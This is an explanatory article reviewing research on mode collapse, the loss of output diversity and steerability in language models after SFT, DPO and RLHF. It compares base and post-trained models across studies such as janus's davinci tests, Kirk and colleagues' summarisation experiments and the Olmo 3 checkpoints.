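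Reasoning RL will probably remove variety among wrong answers early in training. Any loss of variety among right answers should build up over many updates, and it should be worse with small sampling groups and without a KL penalty. Researchers using the same algorithm could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning RL destroys diversity, depending on how long they train.

The theory is much less informative about generalization, because each optimum is defined on the training prompts and does not determine how the network extends the change to other prompts. Lochab and colleagues prove one result that links diversity to robustness. If a shift in conditions makes some right answers unusable, an even spread over the right answers keeps the most probability on usable ones in the worst case. For example, if A and B are both acceptable and one stops working, an even split keeps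 0.5 whichever one fails, and the 5:3 split keeps at least 0.375. The model that gives A 92.5% of the time keeps only 0.075 if A fails.

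## Base models compared with finished assistants

Researchers first noticed the narrowing by giving a base model and an assistant the same prompts. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), an influential early forum post, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. It popularised the term "mode collapse" for a drastic bias toward particular completions.

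### The mode-collapse post and its correction

janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, which samples from a model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. Almost every response said, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to the question, and the model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The answers from davinci varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The most likely number for text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with between about 10% and 70% of the probability, depending on the prompt.

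If post-training had only sharpened the base distribution, raising the temperature should flatten it again. But text-davinci-002's answers about whether bugs are real hardly changed at temperature 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9. Its favoured numbers, apart from 42, seemed unrelated to davinci's. Both observations count against simple sharpening, including the kind that typicality bias would produce. janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue with its most likely tokens. After most small edits, the text returned to the conclusion that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

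The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". That was a reasonable guess, because the reward objective differs from the pretraining objective and OpenAI had described RLHF as its core technique for training the InstructGPT models. Eleven days later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI then released a description of its models. According to a commenter's summary of it under the correction, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the first OpenAI model in this series trained with PPO against a reward model, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

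janus's observations still held after the correction, but the attribution to RLHF did not. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 could show only that something between them had narrowed the outputs. janus attributed the narrowing to RLHF on the basis of theory and a mistaken belief about how text-davinci-002 was trained, and for months dozens of people heard the claim without objecting. text-davinci-002 also almost certainly descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, although janus found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were distributed much like davinci's.

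Blaming supervised training instead would be just as hasty. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told another commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether any of those models had been through RLHF, but if some had, text-davinci-002 may have inherited their narrowness. The same ambiguity affects Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following models.

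A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), compared code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four random-number prompts. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not collapse onto 97, and the base model, code-davinci-002, did not consistently have the highest entropy. The post took this as evidence that training on RLHF models' outputs was not the cause of mode collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so text-davinci-002 cannot have been trained on its outputs, and the earlier RLHF models may have behaved differently. The post acknowledged that GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training is evidence against the claim in its title.

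One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was by far the narrowest of the three GPT-3 models he had used for poetry, and that next-token entropy misses this kind of narrowness. janus's post gives an example from Paul Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, a team accidentally overtrained a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended at a wedding party. Such a model may have many options for each next word and still have only one ending, so comparing single tokens could rank the stages differently from comparing whole texts.

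### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four versions post-trained from it using published recipes. Three are successive checkpoints from the open Tulu 3 recipe: Tulu-SFT, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct, which combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training).

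West and Potts first asked each model for a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10, until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the post-trained models gave too many sevens, and Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. They measured the distance from an even distribution with the χ² statistic, which adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts. It was at least roughly ten times as large for the post-trained models as for the base models. Tulu-SFT was the least uneven of the four. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, though by much less, so sharpening fits this result better than it fits janus's. People asked for a random number also tend to say seven, and a model could pick up the habit from human demonstrations. As in janus's test, raising the temperature did not fix the distribution. When West and Potts raised it until each 8B post-trained model had at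 least as much entropy as the base model, much of the added probability went to invalid answers.

When asked for ten numbers at once, all three 70B Tulu models used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, with χ² values of 18.3 to 22.9 against 29.2, because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet sequences without repeats were the most common kind from every post-trained model. The base models most often repeated three numbers, as fair draws do. Avoiding repeats can therefore make the overall distribution more even while making the next number easier to predict.

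Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. In rock paper scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best reply. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to pick. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

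| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

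The base model scored best in every column, though still far below random play. The Tulu rows allow a rough split by stage. In hide and seek at 8B, the score fell by 52 points at SFT, 32 at DPO and 5 at the final stage of reinforcement learning. In rock paper scissors at the same size, it fell by 4, 10 and 5 points. SFT lowered the score most in hide and seek, and DPO lowered it most in rock paper scissors, even though the models and the kind of opponent were the same. The order was the same at 70B.

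Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, two finished assistants built from the same base model, differ by more than 16 points in rock paper scissors at 70B and by 42 points in hide and seek at 8B. The measured effect of post-training therefore depends on which assistant is compared with the base model. The assistants also received instructions in their chat formats, while the base model often needed a prompt that set up a context, so some of the difference between the base model and the assistants may come from the prompts rather than the training.

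West and Potts generated four-line poems with the 70B models and ran twelve contests, one for each combination of four topics and three qualities (originality, pleasantness and overall preference). Each contest included five poems each from the base model, Tulu-Full and Llama-Instruct, and people judged 60 random pairs. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Overall preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the preference data used in training show the same pattern, training on them would not reward originality. Four winning poems are little evidence for a general claim about creativity, but the published samples show an obvious difference in variety. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", while the base model's five each begin with a different word.

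### Simulated populations

A model's answers can vary without representing different points of view. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tried to separate variation from differences in viewpoint by treating repeated runs of a model as a population of people. In the first task, each of 150 simulated subjects gave the colour it associated with each of 199 words, twice. If people have different ideas about a word, one person's two answers should be closer together than the answers of two different people. If a subject's own answers differ as much as answers from different subjects, the "population" is only one distribution sampled many times. The diversity score measures how far a group is from being a single distribution in this sense. People scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that.

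The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A clustering model then estimated the probability that a group of subjects held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most of the language models had far lower values and did not show the increase from animals to politicians seen in people. Pairs of simulated subjects still agreed about as often as pairs of people did, or less often. The variation in the models' answers was mostly noise and did not sort the subjects into groups with different concepts.

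Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of open 7B models, each with one "non-aligned" and one "aligned" model. Alignment lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of several concepts by about 0.08. However, "non-aligned" here mostly means instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tasks. The remaining pairs compare instruction-tuned models with models that also had preference training, so they can't show the effect of instruction tuning. They don't cleanly isolate the effect of preference training either. Zephyr-Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, for example, are separate fine-tunes of the same base model, so their supervised data differs too. Most of the preference labels came from AI systems rather than people.

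The missing base model is an example of a general problem with comparing base models and finished assistants. Many tests require answers in a set format, which a base model may not produce. Researchers then have to exclude the model, discard its invalid answers or write it a different prompt, and each choice can change the measured difference.

### Similarity within and across assistants

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended requests from real users, and reported 25 models in detail. For each of 100 requests, they drew 50 answers from each model and averaged the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of each pair of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's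 Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers to one request would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer baseline, pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and finds that 20% to 32% of them have a similarity above 0.8. Two descriptions of a phone case, for example, share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study includes human answers to the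 same requests, so nobody knows how much of that excess is unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected 750 new answers from 15 newer models and labelled what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of a set that the original authors shared with them. The rest of the new answers contained many rarer images, with no second group of similar size. The models concentrated on one idea, arguably more than "two clusters" suggests, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

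Neither study can show which stage of training produced the similarity. Both mainly compare finished assistants, many of which have unpublished training recipes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination with synthetic text may explain why different companies' models sound alike. Shared text could enter during pretraining, through SFT on another model's answers, or through preference labels from the same AI judge. Testing the matching base models would show whether the similarity existed before post-training, but not which stage added to it.

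### Losing the default spread and losing steerability

Almost all these tests measure what a model does by default, when the prompt doesn't say whose view or which kind of answer the user wants. Dierking and colleagues separate this from in-context steerability, the ability to take a perspective when the prompt explicitly asks for it. A model that recommends meat dishes by default hasn't lost much if it switches to vegan ones when the user mentions being vegan.

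The distinction is easier to see if we write the default as a mixture. Let $c$ stand for whatever the prompt $x$ leaves open, such as the values of the person answering. Then

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c).$$

Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer as an individualist or a collectivist, and gives that side's typical answer 90% of the time. By default, it gives each answer half the time. Post-training could raise the chance that it answers as an individualist to 98% and change nothing else. The model would then give the individualist answer 88% of the time by default, but would still give the collectivist answer 90% of the time when prompted to answer as a collectivist. Alternatively, post-training could make the model give the individualist answer 88% of the time regardless of the prompt, and a test of default behaviour would produce the same result for both models.

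Dierking and colleagues tested for both losses in their experiment with one-sided labels, which used twelve runs per model, one toward each end of six cultural dimensions. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave each side the higher probability when the prompt requested it. The models were highly steerable at first, but as training continued under any of the three methods, they increasingly picked the trained side regardless of which one the prompt requested, even on topics absent from the training questions. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, but it eventually declined there too.

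This could mean that the models can still identify the other side's answer but don't give it, or that they can no longer identify it. The researchers described one side to the models and asked which of two answers expressed it. Performance on this recognition task often fell about as fast as steerability, and where recognition failed, steering rarely worked. They then fine-tuned the final Llama 3.1 checkpoints on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default mostly stayed in place. The knowledge can't have been erased, because so little training brought it back. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned how to interpret that kind of prompt.

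Developers can also adjust the default separately. Dierking and colleagues add to the RLHF objective a target for how often each perspective should appear. They derive that the best solution changes only the perspectives' shares and leaves the distribution of answers within each perspective as RLHF alone would have it. For example, if RLHF alone gives two perspectives shares of 95% and 5%, giving RLHF and a target of 50% each equal weight produces shares of about 81% and 19%. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved the shares closer to their target while the model still learned to favour the rewarded side on another dimension.

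The experiment shows that SFT, DPO and RLHF can each destroy steerability when the training signal always favours one side. It doesn't measure how much steerability is lost in ordinary post-training, where developers mix many kinds of data, including some that trains a model to follow instructions about tone and viewpoint. One of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already a finished assistant and was highly steerable before the experiment.

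Losing steerability is worse than losing the default spread for someone who uses a model as a conditioned predictor, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because the output has to change with the condition. In the example above, a user who knows that 40% of a population are collectivists can prompt the steerable model once under each condition and weight the results accordingly, which gives a collectivist share of 42%. The same procedure gives 12% with the other model, and no choice of weights would help. Losing the default spread is still a drawback, because the user has to supply the 40%, which a calibrated base model would have estimated itself.

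A predictor also needs the right spread of answers once it is given a condition, and the steerability test doesn't measure that. A model would pass by giving the requested side's answer 99% of the time, even if only 90% of such people would choose it. The random-number prompt in West and Potts is a closer test because it specifies the whole distribution, which the post-trained models failed to reproduce. Describing a person may not be enough to produce the right spread either. Murthy and colleagues gave their models personas with an age, a home town and a job, and these produced less diversity than unrelated or scrambled sentences placed before the question.

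When janus prompted text-davinci-002 with what looked like a Python session calling a random-number function, the model's distribution over numbers was flatter than davinci's. The same code inside a chat produced a much less even distribution. For this task at least, the model could still produce a nearly uniform distribution, but it didn't do so in the question-and-answer format.

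## Supervised tuning against RLHF in controlled experiments

Researchers who train the models themselves know which stages each model has been through. Kirk and colleagues trained their own models in the experiment behind the often-cited claim that RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does but generalizes better. They posted the results in October 2023 and presented them at ICLR in 2024. Their evidence is strong for some parts of the claim but weak for others.

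### The models and the tests

The experiments started from LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. For the main task, summarising Reddit posts, SFT made one pass through about 120,000 posts with summaries written by Reddit users. A reward model, built on the same base model, learned from about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. PPO then trained the SFT model against this reward, with β = 0.05 and the SFT model as the reference, using the SFT posts without their summaries as prompts.

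The RLHF model is therefore the SFT model plus one more stage, and Kirk and colleagues tested both on the same inputs with the same sampling settings. However, the way they selected the runs may have exaggerated the difference in diversity. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the SFT run with the lowest validation loss and the RLHF run with the highest reward. Validation loss gets worse when a model's outputs are less varied than its data, but reward doesn't penalise this, so choosing by reward favours the run that has moved furthest toward high-scoring answers.

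They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model at temperature 0.7. For a second task, instruction following, they used SFT, reward and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback. Those models are also based on LLaMA 7B, but their SFT data came from a single teacher model, text-davinci-003.

The out-of-distribution test for summarisation used CNN and Daily Mail articles. The two for instruction following were AlpacaEval, which collects requests from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. A model's win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to a reference. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 generated the reference answers to the instructions.

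### Win rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In summarization, best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Kirk and colleagues plot these win rates but don't give the exact values. All three methods did worse on news articles, by similar amounts, so none had a clear advantage in generalization relative to its performance on Reddit posts.

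On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three test sets, and both beat SFT. The generalization gaps on AlpacaEval were about equal, and RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions. The claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift therefore depends heavily on one test set.

Direct comparisons between models gave slightly more support. With GPT-4 as judge, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Best-of-16's win rate against SFT rose by a similar amount. In their discussion, however, Kirk and colleagues describe RLHF as generalizing similarly to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts, which is hard to reconcile with that increase.

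Sequential Instructions may also be harder without being further from the training data. Its requests came from an adjusted version of the procedure that produced the training instructions, whereas AlpacaEval draws on other sources. Answer length could also matter, because Kirk and colleagues observe that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which have more room to cover every part of a three-part request. If GPT-4, the judge, also favours length for its own sake, that preference would account for part of RLHF's advantage on this test.

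### GPT-4 and human judges

Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones on 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. Two people judged every comparison with the reference summary. The numbers below are win rates in percent, and the gaps are calculated from them.

| Judge | Model | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40 | 24 | 16 |
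| People | SFT | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| People | RLHF | 48 | 30 | 18 |

GPT-4 preferred RLHF's news summaries to the reference three times as often as it preferred SFT's, but people rated the two models equally on news. RLHF has the smaller gap according to GPT-4, while SFT has the smaller gap according to people. With only 25 inputs, each summary changes GPT-4's scores by four points, so the sample is too small to overturn the main result or to support much confidence in GPT-4 as a judge of this particular difference.

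GPT-4 did better in a larger check against existing human labels. It agreed with 71.7% of them on pairs of Reddit summaries and 65.5% on pairs of news summaries, close to the roughly 70% and 66% agreement among the annotators. It could still favor one model's style despite this overall agreement. The reward model was trained to predict what human annotators prefer, and GPT-4 was prompted to give the ranking that most people would give. RLHF therefore trains a model on something close to what the test measures, while SFT trains it to imitate. In this experiment, "generalizes better" means that a typical judge still likes the answers on new inputs, which doesn't show that the answers are more accurate.

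In a second set of runs, Kirk and colleagues used another reward model instead of GPT-4 as the judge. They trained Meta's OPT models at five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on one part of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest. They split the posts by length, by sentiment or by whether they came from the r/relationships forum. Averaged over the splits, RLHF had higher scores and smaller generalization gaps than SFT. At the largest size, best-of-N with 64 samples did better still. For SFT, the forum and sentiment splits produced almost no gap, so the split by length was the only demanding test. The judging model was also trained on the same collection of human comparisons as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their mistakes, and an RLHF model that exploits a shared mistake would still score well.

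### Why RLHF might generalize better

Kirk and colleagues offer no theory of their own, but they mention two existing ideas, neither of which their experiment tests. Work on imitation learning suggests that a model learns more robust behaviour when it trains on situations that its own actions produce. RLHF does this because the reward model scores answers that the model itself wrote, whereas in SFT the model trains only on other people's answers. The second idea is Yoav Goldberg's 2023 suggestion that SFT can train a model to state things that its internal knowledge contradicts. Rewarding the model's own answers doesn't necessarily do this.

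*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a generalization bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much training data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in a set of features and that the data cover those features adequately. Such a bound usually concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It supports the view that RLHF learns more than its training examples, but it can't explain an advantage over SFT on news articles or multi-step requests.

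### Diversity within and across inputs

In the LLaMA summarization experiments, RLHF summaries of the same input were much less diverse than SFT summaries in both wording (distinct n-grams) and meaning (sentence embeddings). The entailment-based score showed no meaningful difference. Across different inputs, SFT summaries were still generally more diverse, but by a much smaller margin. Kirk and colleagues describe this smaller difference as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF specifically causes mode collapse across inputs.

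The paper prints scores for the OPT runs, averaged over the three ways of splitting the data. The "same post" score measures diversity across 16 summaries of one post, and the "different posts" score measures it across single summaries of different posts. Higher scores mean more diversity.

| OPT size | Wording, same post: SFT | Wording, same post: RLHF | Meaning, same post: SFT | Meaning, same post: RLHF | Meaning, different posts: SFT | Meaning, different posts: RLHF |
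|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest RLHF model wrote practically the same summary every time, even at temperature 1. It scored 0.07 for diversity of wording, while sixteen copies of one summary would score about 0.06, because only a sixteenth of their word sequences would be distinct. Most comparisons of finished assistants show a far smaller loss of diversity.

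The same model lost no diversity across inputs, matching its SFT counterpart on all three metrics, including wording (0.87 for both) and entailment (0.32 for both). It had settled on one summary for each post, but its summaries still varied from post to post as much as the SFT model's did. The collapse across inputs that Kirk and colleagues report appears in the smaller OPT models and, weakly, in LLaMA 7B, but not in the largest OPT model. Their per-input result is much more consistent across models, except for the entailment score, which fell sharply for every OPT model (from 0.06 to −1.54 at the largest size) but barely moved for LLaMA.

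The results for the smallest models also suggest that the narrowing does not require a reward that reflects human preferences. In a separate check, reward models built on the 125M and 350M models picked the human-preferred summary 48% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. RLHF at those sizes still cut the wording score from about 0.8 to 0.15. A reward model that cannot predict human preferences can still consistently favour some texts over others, and optimising for those texts is enough to make the outputs alike.

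### The reward model or the optimiser

Across inputs, LLaMA's best-of-16 outputs were about as diverse as SFT outputs, or more diverse, in wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain RLHF's loss of diversity across inputs. In the OPT runs, the difference between best-of-N and RLHF disappears at the largest model size, where they scored 0.71 and 0.73 for diversity of meaning.

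They did not report per-input diversity for best-of-N, which is where RLHF's loss was large. Some of the answer follows from arithmetic. A summary that the SFT model writes with probability $p$ has a chance of

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

of appearing among 16 samples, and best-of-16 can't return it more often than that. If $p$ is 0.01, the limit is 15%. A particular full-length summary usually has a far smaller probability, so best-of-16 could not return nearly identical texts the way the largest OPT model did after RLHF. Repeated updates can, because each one starts from the model that the previous one has already narrowed.

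The cause of the lost diversity in meaning is less certain. Suppose 10% of the SFT model's summaries of a post emphasise the writer's quarrel with a sister, and the reward model always scores those highest. At least one would appear among 16 samples 81% of the time, so best-of-16 would raise their share from 10% to 81%. Selection by the reward model could therefore remove much of the variety in content without making the wording repetitive. Measuring per-input diversity for best-of-16 would have shown how much of the loss came from preferences and how much from PPO.

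Best-of-16 also shows that better scores don't always reduce diversity across inputs. On summarisation, it had a higher win rate than RLHF and kept as much across-input diversity as SFT, though it requires generating 16 summaries to get one. Kirk and colleagues describe an inherent tension between generalization and diversity in current methods, but leave open whether better methods could avoid it.

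### A stronger KL penalty reduced diversity

Kirk and colleagues trained more summarisation models with different values of the KL penalty weight, β. Raising β reduced the win rate, as they expected, but it also reduced per-input diversity, so a stronger penalty did not recover the diversity that had been lost.

Diversity should instead rise with β, because the objective's optimum moves closer to the SFT model. If the optimiser worked as intended, the decline in diversity could not continue indefinitely, because at a large enough β the best option is to stay at the SFT model. The result suggests that these runs ended some way from the optimum. Kirk and colleagues do not explain it, and they do not chart diversity during training, which might have shown when it fell. They report that PPO's progress levelled off after about 250 updates, a third of the number they had planned, and that they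 stopped early.

In Dierking and colleagues' steerability experiments, by contrast, a weaker penalty had the expected effect. Both results could be right, since the experiments measured different properties on different tasks. But Kirk and colleagues' sweep is good reason not to assume that a larger β will preserve diversity in a real training run.

### The missing base model

These diversity scores don't cover the base model, so they measure how much diversity RLHF removes from an SFT model but not how much SFT had already removed. If SFT had reduced the base model's score for meaning from 0.9 to 0.45, for example, its effect would be slightly larger than that of RLHF, which reduced the score from 0.45 to 0.06. SFT is unlikely to have greatly reduced diversity of wording, because the SFT model still scored close to the maximum, as Kirk and colleagues note.

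The SFT data probably helped keep the outputs varied. Thousands of Reddit users wrote the summaries, each in their own way, and the model saw each summary only once. Most assistants learn from a smaller or more uniform set of demonstrations, so comparing SFT with RLHF could give quite different results for them.

AlpacaFarm could have tested this, since its SFT model learned from a single teacher. In preliminary tests, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models. They suspect that the metrics work poorly on long answers and that RLHF's longer outputs confound the comparison. Alternatively, the SFT model may have copied a teacher whose answers already lacked diversity, leaving RLHF little to remove. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the base model's scores.

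Kirk and colleagues' evidence that RLHF reduces diversity comes from one task, summarizing posts. A loss of variety does little harm there, because a post has only a few main points and a reader needs only one good summary. On their conference slides, they answer "It depends!" to the broader question of which method to use. They recommend considering SFT for story writing and for red-teaming, where testers need many different prompts to find a model's weaknesses. That advice is plausible, but they didn't measure diversity on either task. Their main LLaMA results also come from a single model size. OPT adds four smaller sizes, but its largest model is no bigger than LLaMA 7B.

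### Variety in tokens and in whole answers

The scores above all compare finished texts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. They trained a series of models in a controlled setup, measured both kinds of diversity after each step, and compared their models with some open-weight ones. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two kinds of diversity differently.

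A model can have higher next-token entropy than another even though its outputs differ less in content. For example, one model might choose evenly among ten unrelated stories with its first token, then write the chosen 100-token story without further variation. The first choice carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of entropy, which averages to 0.033 bits per token. A second model might always tell the same story but choose evenly between two synonyms at every position, which averages to one bit per token, thirty times as much. A researcher who measured only next-token entropy would conclude that the second model was more varied.

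The training signals give some reason to expect this difference between the stages. SFT's loss compares the model with the data at every token, so it acts directly on next-token probabilities. A reward model scores the whole answer, and if two wordings get the same score, the reward doesn't favour either. Reward training could therefore reduce the number of stories a model tells without limiting how it phrases them, though the OPT models lost both kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues' study when they blame the reward step in creative tasks, but the study's results may point to a different stage for next-token predictions.

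### Evidence that supervised tuning can also narrow a model

Later studies found that SFT doesn't always preserve as much variety as it did with the Reddit summaries. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the repetitiveness of fine-tuned models to SFT, which pushes a model to copy the narrow range of its training examples. Larger models lost more variety. Kirk and colleagues' OPT results show the same pattern faintly, with SFT's score for diversity of meaning falling from 0.50 at the smallest size to 0.45 at the largest. An alternative, annotation-anchored training, can reduce the collapse to about a sixth of what SFT causes.

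SFT can also make outputs more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as a higher average similarity between outputs than in the target data, so a model can also be too varied. Whether a model is too varied or too narrow depends on the model and the dataset, and further fine-tuning can bring its diversity closer to the target in either case, as expected from a loss that rewards matching the data. Kirk and colleagues could not apply the same standard within a single input, because their Reddit dataset has only one summary per post and so doesn't show how much different people's summaries of the same post would vary.

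On reasoning problems, SFT can reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning does. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k falls rapidly during SFT while pass@1 improves, as the model converges on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. Subsequent reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k. The stage that reduces diversity most can also differ between models trained with the same sequence of methods. Karouzos and colleagues found such a difference between two lines of Olmo 3, apparently because the SFT data for one line was broader than for the other.

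## Tracing diversity through released checkpoints

The Olmo 3 release includes a checkpoint from every post-training stage, together with the training data, so anyone can measure where diversity falls without training a model. Karouzos and colleagues did so for 13 models of seven billion parameters on 15 tasks. They conclude that the composition of the training data, more than the training method, determines where diversity collapses.

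### Three lines from one base model

The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, all generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO stage then used about 200,000 pairs, and the reasoning RL stage after it used about 105,000 prompts.

The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from several sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. Their DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. It shared its pool of prompts with the Think line but added longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, the checkpoint that had already learned from the two reasoning models, rather than from the base model.

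The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. The developers rewarded them for mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or a mixture of these, and trained two of them for longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes removing overlaps between the RL-Zero prompts and the pretraining data so that the effects of leaked answers would not be mistaken for those of reinforcement learning.

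Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task. They deleted the reasoning traces before scoring, so their results concern only final answers. The tasks include summaries, short programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested values.

### The change at each stage

The table gives the change in semantic diversity, measured by the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The numbers are percentages of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

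| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The average distance falls from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score falls from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8.

Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think line as collapsing at SFT and the Instruct line as collapsing at DPO. The Think claim is clearly right, since SFT removed at least 45% of the base model's diversity on every task. The Instruct claim is overstated, because SFT accounts for more of that line's average loss than DPO does. SFT also accounts for more of the loss on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories (49% against 9%). DPO accounts for more on the other six: two sets of news summaries, two sets of competition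 mathematics, predicting what a program will output, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Reinforcement learning changed little on average. It raised diversity slightly in the Think line, mostly on summaries, instructions and code, and lowered it slightly in the Instruct line. The researchers suggest that the Think model's diversity was already so low that it could only rise. That may be right, but each checkpoint comes from a single training run, and a repeat could easily differ by four or five points. The largest drop at this stage was in the Instruct line on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and equaled 37% of the base model's diversity. More than half of that drop reversed a 21% rise from DPO, the previous stage.

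### More varied wording, more similar meaning

Variety of wording, however, often increased. On story prompts, the length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models express nearly the same content in varied words.

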